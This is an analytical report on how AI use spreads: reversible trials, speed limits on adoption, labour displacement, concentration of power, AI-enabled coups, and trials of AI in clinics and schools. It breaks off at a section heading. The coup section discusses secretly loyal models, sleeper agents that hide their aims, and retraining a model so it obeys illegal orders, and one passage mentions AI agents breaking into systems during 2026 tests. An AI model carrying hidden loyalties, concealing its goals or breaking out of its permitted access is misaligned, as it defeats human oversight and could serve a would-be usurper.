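Learning from use helps only if people can act on what they learn. A developer can withdraw a closed model in an afternoon, but its users must also be able to work without it. A hospital that has dismissed its pharmacists cannot go back to checking prescriptions by hand the next morning. A hospital trying out an AI system therefore needs to keep enough trained staff, or another system, for as long as the trial lasts.

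The harm must also end when use ends. A chatbot that gives wrong opening hours stops doing so when the developer switches it off, but pupils who have had a chatbot do their writing for three years will still be unable to write when it disappears. The last column of the table shows this second case, in which a small trial is still worthwhile but a large one does more harm than the knowledge is worth. Releasing a model's weights is worse still, because nobody can then end its use.

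A trial can become harder to reverse as it grows. If the system fails, a ministry can send extra staff to five hospitals, but it may not have enough for 500. By then, the supplier may also depend on the contract, and patients may have grown to like the service. A ministry that wants to learn by using the system should therefore decide before the trial what result would end it and who has the authority to end it.

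### Speed limits

People usually learn about a new technology both by using it and by waiting. A drug trial with 10,000 patients reveals more than one with 100, but neither can reveal a side effect that takes ten years to appear until ten years have passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and can never scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares more about success or less about failure than society does.

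One proposal is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how widely a technology may be used at each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go faster. For example, a ministry might allow an AI system in 10 hospitals this year and 50 next year if the first 10 report no serious problems.

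Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case guarantee than this limit on adoption. A company more eager to adopt the technology than society is will stay below the limit only if it has learned something worrying or thinks it soon might. Society benefits from that caution too, so letting the company choose any level below the limit does at least as well as controlling adoption directly. They also show that the regulator never has a reason to abandon the rule later, which matters because companies will press it to.

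A rule that is best in the worst case may be too strict on average, since a company with good evidence that its product is safe must still wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

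Slower expansion also gives people time to reduce the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a bad technology that may become good, for instance because researchers find a vaccine or legislators pass a law. The speed limit is still the best rule in the extended model.

### When speed itself does the harm

Adopting a technology quickly can be harmful even if everyone knows exactly what it does. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) compares two economies in which AI eventually takes over the same 35% of work. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years in one economy and 4.4 years in the other. Workers who lose their jobs need retraining, and each economy can retrain and place at most about 2.6% of the workforce a year.

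In the slow economy, the number of people losing their jobs never exceeds this capacity. In the fast one, it peaks at nearly 9% of the workforce a year. Queues for retraining grow, and 26% of those who lose their jobs give up and leave the labour force for good, compared with 8% in the slow economy. In a country with 100 million workers, that would be about 8.2 million people instead of 2.5 million.

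The faster economy also gets its productivity gains earlier. Levy Yeyati calculates that AI must raise labour productivity by at least 7.2% for these earlier gains to make up for the harm, or by 12% if time outside work is given no value. The estimates used for comparison range from 1.4% to 9.4%, so fast adoption is worthwhile only if the actual gain is near the top of that range. But if the country could retrain twice as many people, a gain of 3.4% would be enough. Spending on retraining could therefore be an alternative to slowing down.

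The 35% is an assumption. If AI took over 25% of work instead, the necessary gain would fall to 3.8%, and at 45% it would rise to 9.9%. The queue is a more general problem, because each worker who loses a job at the peak of even the slow transition makes others wait longer, which costs those others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Employers have no reason to consider this cost, so companies left to themselves may automate too quickly even if each would save money by doing so.

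### Whether anyone uses the time

Delay makes a dangerous technology safer only if somebody does useful work in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a government that wants to promise both that the monthly risk of losing control of AI will never exceed a certain level and that the development of more powerful AI will not fall more than a year behind, in case a rival catches up. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

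Gan gives a scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, in which developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months at the assumed rate of progress, even if developers used all their computing power for it. The government has 30 months in total, so it can keep both promises only if safety research goes at least 57% as fast as assumed.

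In one plan that works at a slightly higher rate of 69%, developers spend the first year entirely on safety research and then resume development at the original pace. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan acknowledges that these figures depend on guesses about the danger and about research. They should not reassure anyone by themselves.

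Gan also distinguishes the danger of running an existing system from the danger of creating a stronger one. Slowing development does not reduce the first danger, which builds up for as long as the system is in use. A country that halted development would still have to decide how widely to spread the systems it already has.

### Which AI risks fit which model

Gans's assumptions best fit everyday errors in closed chatbots. Users encounter these errors quickly, and developers can correct them for everyone, which stops most of the harm at once. Even here, a trial should be no larger than necessary to reveal the errors.

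Dependence and lost skills appear only after people have used a technology for some time, so neither rapid adoption nor a ban would reveal them soon. Limiting the speed of adoption suits these harms better. A school system could let some schools use a chatbot for several years and compare their pupils with those at other schools before allowing it everywhere.

An open-weight model that could help someone make a pathogen fits Gans's assumptions worst, because a pandemic could be the event that reveals the danger. If the damage in the worked example were 8,000 instead of 8 and nobody could undo it, a trial would be worthwhile only below 0.025% of full use. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot keep use below that limit. The developer can learn by waiting to publish them, but only if researchers use the time to test what novices and experts can do with the model. Giving vetted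 scientists a closed version would be a trial that the developer could end.

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions suit this danger better, but their rule that time without a disaster is evidence of safety should be applied with care. There may be no attacks only because attackers haven't obtained the model yet. Developers also replace AI models far more often than once every 20 years. With the values in their example, two years without a disaster lower the probability that one is possible from 20% to only about 18%, and then a new model may arrive with new dangers.

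Hacking and misaligned agents fall in between. A developer can restrict a closed model, and software companies can repair many of the flaws it finds, but stolen medical records cannot be made private again. Controlled tests can reveal a lot if they really are controlled, but the break-ins during tests in 2026 showed that they aren't always. Some systems might cause a permanent loss of control. The weaker the evidence that small failures would come first, the stronger the reason to keep such systems to a few places where people can still switch them off.

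### What the models leave out

All these models cover one economy with one government. A country that adopts slowly may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that fears this will be tempted to ignore its own limit on the speed of adoption. Gan's one-year deadline stands in for a rival, but the rival never reacts to what the government does.

Other countries can also make waiting more attractive. If a neighbour runs the trial in the worked example, a country that waits gets the full 0.8 and the neighbour bears any harm from it. Each government would then prefer another country to go first. People in rich countries currently use AI more, so poorer countries could learn from that experience before committing scarce money. But they would learn less about a chatbot's errors in Chichewa, or about what happens in a clinic with no doctor to correct it.

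Acemoglu and Lensman also treat a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. They accept that a different attitude to risk could greatly change the results, especially if the loss is human extinction. Their main model also assumes that nobody can prevent misuse, and they note that faster adoption might be best if regulation could. In the worked example, defences that cut the damage from 8 to 4 would make immediate full use worth 1.0, more than the 0.8 from waiting, as long as the harm stopped when use stopped. If the harm recurred, waiting would still be better.

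The models mostly add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Levy Yeyati, for instance, gives a displaced worker's loss no more weight than anyone else's gain. In the worked example, a trial at a tenth of full use causes an average loss of 0.06 and makes a later gain of 0.8 possible. The total of 0.74 is the same whether the patients in the trial share in the gain or it all goes to richer hospitals elsewhere. But in the second case the patients have taken a risk for other people's benefit, so the ministry would need their informed consent and should set aside some of the gain to compensate anyone the system injures.

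## Power: whether wide access disperses or concentrates it

A hospital that runs on one company's AI system depends on that company, even if the system never makes a mistake. When thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries do the same, the company can raise its prices, change how its model answers or refuse service. Supporters of wide access still see it as the best protection against a few people monopolising AI.

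The two sides often mean different things by "access". A customer of a closed model can use it only as long as the developer allows, while someone with a copy of a capable model and a computer that can run it also controls it.

### How wider use can concentrate power

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle that favours the companies already ahead. Computing power lets a company train better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments buy more computing power. Grey and Segerie describe a similar cycle in which data improves the models, better models attract more users, and those users supply more data. In 2025 they counted five companies whose models underlay a great many applications, so each company can change many products at once.

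This cycle doesn't guarantee a permanent lead, because cheaper rivals such as Kimi K3 can catch up, and customers can threaten to leave as long as several developers compete for them. But customers are less able to find out whether a developer's claims are true. Researchers without industrial-scale computing often cannot reproduce or challenge what a developer says about its most advanced systems, so a government that wants to regulate those systems may have to rely on the developer's own account.

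Open weights spread control as well as use. If a town council in Kenya downloads a model, the developer in California can't raise its price or take it away. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects open weights to let more companies enter the market, help people in developing regions study and adapt advanced models, and give more people influence over how AI is tested and governed.

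The council still has no say in what went into the model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that publishing the weights does not settle who governs the training data or the computers. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that whoever controls a popular development platform, such as PyTorch, can shape how everyone else designs their models. The council also depends on the developer for the next version, which the developer may keep closed.

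### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The American government showed in June 2026 how little control customers have. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to Fortune (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

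The US government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and saw the model find a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

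Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and outsiders could not easily check its account because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers had gone without the models for nearly three weeks.

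A letter to one company interrupted access to Fable, which was available to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's, so the harm was probably modest. But a hospital that had built its work around Fable would have needed a substitute that evening.

If Fable had been able to help someone start a pandemic, the power to withdraw it so quickly would have been extremely valuable. Somebody other than the user can switch off a closed model, which makes it safer than an open one in this respect but also leaves its users less free. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

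### What it takes to run a large open model

To escape this kind of control, people need both a model's weights and a computer that can run them. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly as much as 90 home computers with 16 gigabytes each. A machine with eight 192-gigabyte data-centre chips could hold them. A university or a large hospital group could buy one, but a family or a village clinic could not.

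Most people who want to use a model this large therefore have to rent computers from a company. They are still freer than customers of a closed model, because they can take the same model to another company. But a government can pressure the companies that rent out the computers. In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, Leicht expects officials to discourage open models partly in this way.

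Organisations with identical weights can also have very unequal power. Suppose a city runs a model on eight chips and a company runs it on 800,000. In a lawsuit between them, the company can put 100,000 times as many copies to work on the case. Dispersing control therefore requires spreading computers as well as models. The public support for computing power requested in the open-weights letter would help a little.

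### AI-enabled coups

A coup would be the most extreme concentration of power within a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to carry one out, even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse. Forethought considers what happens when AI systems surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. No such systems existed when it published the report.

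One danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. Suppose a country facing a war replaces many of its soldiers with robots. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but in their hurry they don't specify which takes priority. If the president later orders the robots to surround parliament, they may obey.

The head of an AI company could also have the company's AI systems train the next model to be secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. But in 2025 it was still very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a leading model without colleagues noticing.

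A few executives or officials could keep the most powerful AI systems to themselves and use them to hack an army's autonomous weapons, or to design and build their own in secret. They might not need a large force, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

AI could also help a leader concentrate power without staging a coup. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A tax office that can inspect only one company in a hundred might use AI to inspect every company that supports the opposition.

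### What wider access would do about a coup

Wider access does most to prevent a few people from having exclusive use of powerful AI. Forethought thinks that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everybody had the same capabilities, because others could keep it in check. For example, an opposition party with as good an AI adviser as the president's might foresee the president's plan to take over and prepare for it.

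But customers would not get the same capabilities as AI companies, which use new models internally for months before releasing them and give the public more restricted versions. Someone planning a coup could also have the opposition's account closed just before acting. A group with its own model and computers would be better protected, but if AI had begun to improve itself quickly, a six-month-old model might be of little use against the newest one.

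A secret loyalty in a model becomes more dangerous as the model spreads, because more institutions come to depend on the model. But spreading control of AI systems can help expose the loyalty, because auditors with strong AI systems of their own don't have to rely on the suspect company's systems, and anybody can examine published weights. Forethought thinks auditors also need the training data, and ideally the code, which open-weight developers may not publish.

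Neither kind of access does much to stop an army of robots that openly obeys one person, because citizens with good chatbots would still be facing armed machines. Open weights might even help the person in command. Forethought wants AI companies to write limits on government use into their contracts, but a government that downloads a model needs no contract, and its engineers can train the model to stop refusing illegal orders.

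Protection against that danger has to come from how governments organise their armed forces. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy from several independent suppliers. These rules would be hard to enforce against a popular president in wartime. Forethought still expects them to help, partly because many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity came up.

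### The intelligence curse

A government can neglect its citizens without a coup. In some oil-rich countries, rulers rely on oil revenue instead of taxes, so they have less reason to care whether the public prospers. Economists call this the resource curse. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the idea to AI.

Today, states and companies have selfish reasons to invest in people. A state needs healthy, educated workers to produce things and pay taxes, and a company trains its staff because it depends on them. If AI did nearly all the work, a state could fund itself with taxes from a few AI companies. Its rulers would then gain little from funding schools and hospitals. People might keep their votes, but they could no longer exert pressure by going on strike.

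Countries can avoid the resource curse. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. That suggests countries should strengthen their institutions before AI takes over much of the work. Drago and Laine want to do this, but they don't think institutions will survive on their own if powerful people no longer need everyone else. So they also want to "harden" the world against AI catastrophes and spread AI widely.

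Drago and Laine want to harden the world partly to protect freedom. After an AI-assisted pandemic, frightened people might accept central control that they would reject today. Drago and Laine cite a thought experiment by Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials respond to anything suspicious. They also oppose less extreme proposals, such as a single national AI project, because revolutionary governments have often promised to give up emergency powers and then kept them. Monitoring sewage for new viruses and rewriting insecure software could make a catastrophe less likely, which would give governments less reason to take such powers.

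Drago and Laine compare the diffusion they want to the spread of personal computers, which gave individuals and start-ups a tool that might otherwise have served mainly large companies and bureaucracies. A small firm, for instance, could adapt a model using what it knows about local customers. In the short term, they want such tools to keep people economically necessary for longer. Later, when fewer people can compete with AI, they want many people to own and direct the systems that do the work.

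### Whether diffusion would make people less necessary

The same diffusion could bring on the intelligence curse sooner if it mostly spreads automation. Drago and Laine therefore want developers to build tools that people direct instead of agents that replace them. But employers decide what to buy, and many will prefer whatever costs less than wages.

Even a tool that helps workers can reduce the number of jobs. Suppose a company's 100 translators each become twice as productive and its customers buy 50% more translation. The company then needs only 75 of them. Those 75 still have some power, because the company cannot run without them. If an AI agent did the whole job, the company would need no translators and could ignore a strike. So how much power workers lose depends both on how many lose their jobs and on whether the employer still needs any of them.

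American workers are receiving a smaller share of the country's income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, using a different measure.

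Most of this decline cannot be due to AI, because it began long before chatbots. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, published in June 2026 on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reports that labour's share stayed around 63% through the late 20th century and started to fall in the early 2000s. It attributes only 1.6 percentage points of the fall to the period since the pandemic. This recent drop resembled those in earlier business cycles and, like the previous two, came from changes within industries. Automation inside companies would also appear as a change within industries, so the result does not rule out AI, but it gives no sign of anything new.

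S&P Global (2026), by contrast, calls AI a leading contributor to the fall in labour's share since the pandemic. It quotes an analyst at the credit union Navy Federal, who argues that companies are spending heavily on AI and data storage and that the returns go largely to shareholders. This is plausible, but a boom in building data centres could reduce labour's share even if AI had not yet replaced many workers.

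A fall in labour's share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay either. If the economy grows by 10% while that share falls from 52% to 50%, total pay still rises by almost 6%. A clearer warning sign of the intelligence curse would be companies and governments cutting spending on training and schools because they no longer need the people who would benefit.

### If cheap weapons favour attackers

Dispersing power could be deadlier than concentrating it if AI makes extremely destructive weapons cheap. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that defenders cannot keep up because they have to protect against every such weapon, while an attacker needs only one that works. If there were ten such weapons and society had a 90% chance of finding a good defence against each, it would have only a 35% chance of being safe from all ten.

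The essay therefore favours a monopoly, probably held by the American and Chinese governments, over AI that could produce these weapons. Ordinary people could still use AI medical researchers, for example, but they would not control them, and a central authority would first make sure that the systems would not help with weapons.

As a simplified example, suppose a capability could help someone seize power or kill a great many people. Each organisation that holds it has a 5% chance of trying to seize power, and each of the other holders has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt. Each holder also has a 0.2% chance of letting the capability leak to terrorists.

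| Holders | Chance of a successful takeover | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 20 | almost zero | 3.9% |
| 100 | almost zero | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 86.5% |

If a leak and a takeover were equally bad, eight holders would be best. If a leak were five times as bad as a takeover, a single holder would be best, assuming somebody has to hold the capability. If a leak did no harm, as many holders as possible would be best.

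Forethought would, roughly, share strategic-advice AI widely, because most people could use it safely, and give hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems. It would not share military capabilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them so that no one had sole control. This leaves out the possibility that the holders of a capability join forces. Two governments that are supposed to check each other might instead agree to dominate everyone else.

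The essay expresses fairly little concern about that danger. AI could make a good life so cheap to provide that a few generous rulers could support everyone else. If less generous rulers objected, the generous ones could threaten to use their own weapons. But this plan requires that some rulers be generous and that the others believe their threats, and everyone else would have no way to replace the rulers.

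A commenter on the essay replies that many people enjoy having power over others, often more than they enjoy being kind. The commenter thinks ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that being economically useful was never enough to secure those rights, because slaves are useful too. The commenter therefore considers cheap weapons that favour attackers a good thing.

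The point about slaves is a serious objection to the intelligence curse argument. Workers have power only if they are needed and free to refuse work, so keeping people useful will not protect them unless the law also protects their right to strike or leave. The comparison with firearms is much weaker. A peasant can aim a gun at one knight, but a contagious virus would also kill the peasant's neighbours, so the threat of releasing one gives power mainly to people who don't care who dies.

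### An authoritarian state with the strongest models

Power can also become concentrated in one country. In Anthropic's July reply to the open-weights letter, Dario Amodei wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government with stronger models than America's, which it could use to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the weights are open, because the most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to China's army for its drones and to its security ministry for surveillance.

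If Amodei is right about this, neither banning open models nor giving everyone else a chatbot would reduce the gravest danger. Open weights might help dissidents work without a company watching them, but their government would still have far more computers and control the police. A rival state can benefit even from a closed model, because its companies can distil it, though Amodei does not think distillation would let them catch up with American developers.

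The chip controls Amodei favours would leave the strongest AI in the United States, so it would matter more who controls AI there. Forethought warns that if one country gained an extreme advantage through AI, anyone who staged a coup in that country could effectively dominate the rest of the world. People in Malawi would then have rulers they could not vote out, whichever country was ahead. Someone who shares his fear therefore has a particularly strong reason to want limits on the power of American leaders and AI companies.

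### Dividing control over access

Leicht accepts that AI poses real security risks and expects governments to restrict it whatever its supporters say. He worries that they will do so in a way that concentrates power in the American executive. He describes a pattern in which officials overreact to a real danger, partly retreat after protests, and keep some of their new authority. The June withdrawal partly fits this pattern. The Commerce Department lifted its order, but Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking first.

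He also worries about secrecy. A recent executive order gives the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, a central role in deciding which models count as a security concern. Once that information is classified, intelligence officials can argue that only they know enough to make decisions about AI.

Leicht would divide the authority instead. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become better at testing models than the government is. He admits that none of this would stop a government determined to take control, but it would make overreach less tempting.

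Measures like these need not make anyone less safe. Congress could let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model immediately, but require the department to give a court its reasons within a few days and publish whatever it safely can. Under such a law, officials could still have stopped Fable on the evening of 12 June, but they would then have had to persuade a judge that a few minor software flaws justified keeping it from everyone until the end of the month.

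## Everyday use: who gains, who is harmed and who decides

Most people who use AI want something ordinary, such as help with an equation or advice about a rash. Spreading AI for these purposes is worthwhile if it leaves people better off than they would be without it. The best evidence comes from trials that compare similar patients or pupils with and without AI, several of them in Africa.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

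Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work of family doctors. Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. The officer has to read a red alert before continuing but can ignore its advice.

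*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Doctors who later read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But when Penda telephoned the patients, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

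Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in the same network to test whether patients recovered better when clinicians had the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

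In those raw figures, the group without AI did slightly better, but the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. A large short-term benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

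The tool did improve notes and treatment plans. It cost about four cents per patient and seems to have saved about 15 cents on antibiotics. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The trial could also have missed rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting a closer look. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the officer said the child would otherwise "have just gone home". A baby sent home with such a defect might still seem well two weeks later, so the trial might not have counted the missed diagnosis as a failure.

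Notes can also improve without care improving. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a treatment plan for each and revised it after feedback from an AI model. A doctor then examined and treated each patient. For 491 of the patients, the doctor also compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

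The health workers found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients noticed little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests and add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases they detected. An AI model given only the notes lacks any information the health worker failed to ask for or write down. Korom and colleagues also relied on doctors reading notes to measure errors, so the reductions they found may overstate the benefit to patients.

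The trials also give reason to doubt that a human in charge will filter out bad advice. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. At Penda, experts considered 92% of the red alerts mostly or entirely sound, yet officers fully followed only 19.5%.

### Simulated patients and old cases

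AI does much better when researchers judge only its answers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) reports that in Rwanda, the best models scored about 4.5 out of 5 for their answers to clinical questions. Google's Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than local general practitioners. Its answers were slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still better than the clinicians'.

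In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" suggest diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. The system worked through 304 very difficult published cases step by step, seeing only the results of tests it ordered. It was right 83% of the time, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Doctors with textbooks and internet search were right 36% of the time, and doctors without them 22%. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

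The doctors were generalists, but hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists. The simulation also did not show what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Researchers at that hospital and Harvard had already tested an OpenAI model on records of the emergency department's past patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In one case, it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus explained the symptoms. Real records are messier than written test cases, but the model still relied on a person to examine the patient and decide what to record.

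These newer systems are much stronger than the GPT-4o that Penda used, so a trial today might show a larger benefit. But the Kano study suggests a better model would solve only part of the problem. Even when the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had noted, its feedback closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

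The results for pupils are more encouraging. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied an after-school English programme in nine schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils of about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot for up to twelve 90-minute sessions, while a teacher kept them on task. On the final test, pupils who won a place by lottery scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

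However, the other pupils received no extra sessions, so some of the gain may come from up to 18 more hours of supervised English practice. Also, only 64% of pupils with a place and 50% of those without one took the final test. The researchers still found a benefit when they made cautious assumptions about the pupils who missed it, but the effect on the overall score fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they left out the largest school.

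Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) avoids the problem of extra time. In Sierra Leone, 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms took part for about two months in late 2025. Half the classrooms used Gemini in some of their ordinary maths lessons, and the others continued as usual. An outside organisation wrote the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance.

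Both reports convert their results into school years, about 1.5 to 2 in Nigeria and 1.2 to 1.7 in Sierra Leone. These gains are smaller than they sound, because pupils in poorer countries often learn little in an ordinary year. *five recent ai tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that they learn 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. Dividing the overall Nigerian gain of 0.31 by those numbers gives 1.5 to 2.1 years. But the overall gain also counts answers to questions about AI and digital skills, and the gain in English alone is 1.1 to 1.6 years.

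Pupils who were already ahead gained the most in both countries. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 for a pupil who started equally far below. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes also gained more, perhaps because many of the others had hardly used a computer. Teachers led the lessons in Sierra Leone and supervised the sessions in Nigeria, so neither trial shows what would happen in a school with a chatbot but no teacher.

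### Advice for farmers

The evidence on farming is more limited. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that farmers seemed satisfied with AI advice, but 30% of those surveyed had a university or similar qualification, and nobody had yet measured the effect on harvests. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a plan to test the chatbot Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages and track yields and income.

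Weather forecasts show how useful information can be if farmers can act on it. In the Indian state of Telangana, researchers gave farmers in 100 villages a forecast of the monsoon's arrival more than a month ahead. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, farmers who had expected the rains too early planted 22% less land than similar farmers in villages without the forecast, and those who had expected them too late planted 21% more. Average food consumption rose by 7%.

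J-PAL does not say that AI produced that forecast. But in 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative at the University of Chicago, which helped design the programme. Once trained, such a model can run on a laptop. If its forecasts are as accurate as the one in Telangana, they should be similarly useful. But a wrong forecast could mislead millions of farmers in the same season.

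### Lost skills and vulnerable users

A tool can help people with a task but leave them less able to do it later on their own. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with maths practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those with none, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The chatbots in the Nigeria and Sierra Leone lessons also gave hints instead of answers, which may be why pupils learned from them.

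Experienced professionals may also lose skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. At Penda, however, the share of visits in which the clinician's first attempt triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that the clinicians were learning from the tool.

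Harm to vulnerable chatbot users is harder to measure. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or at least 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made them safer or less safe. Some may have told it what they could not tell anyone else, but families of users who died by suicide have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicides.

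*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. To find out which causes which, researchers would have to limit some people's use at random.

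### Voting advice and persuasion

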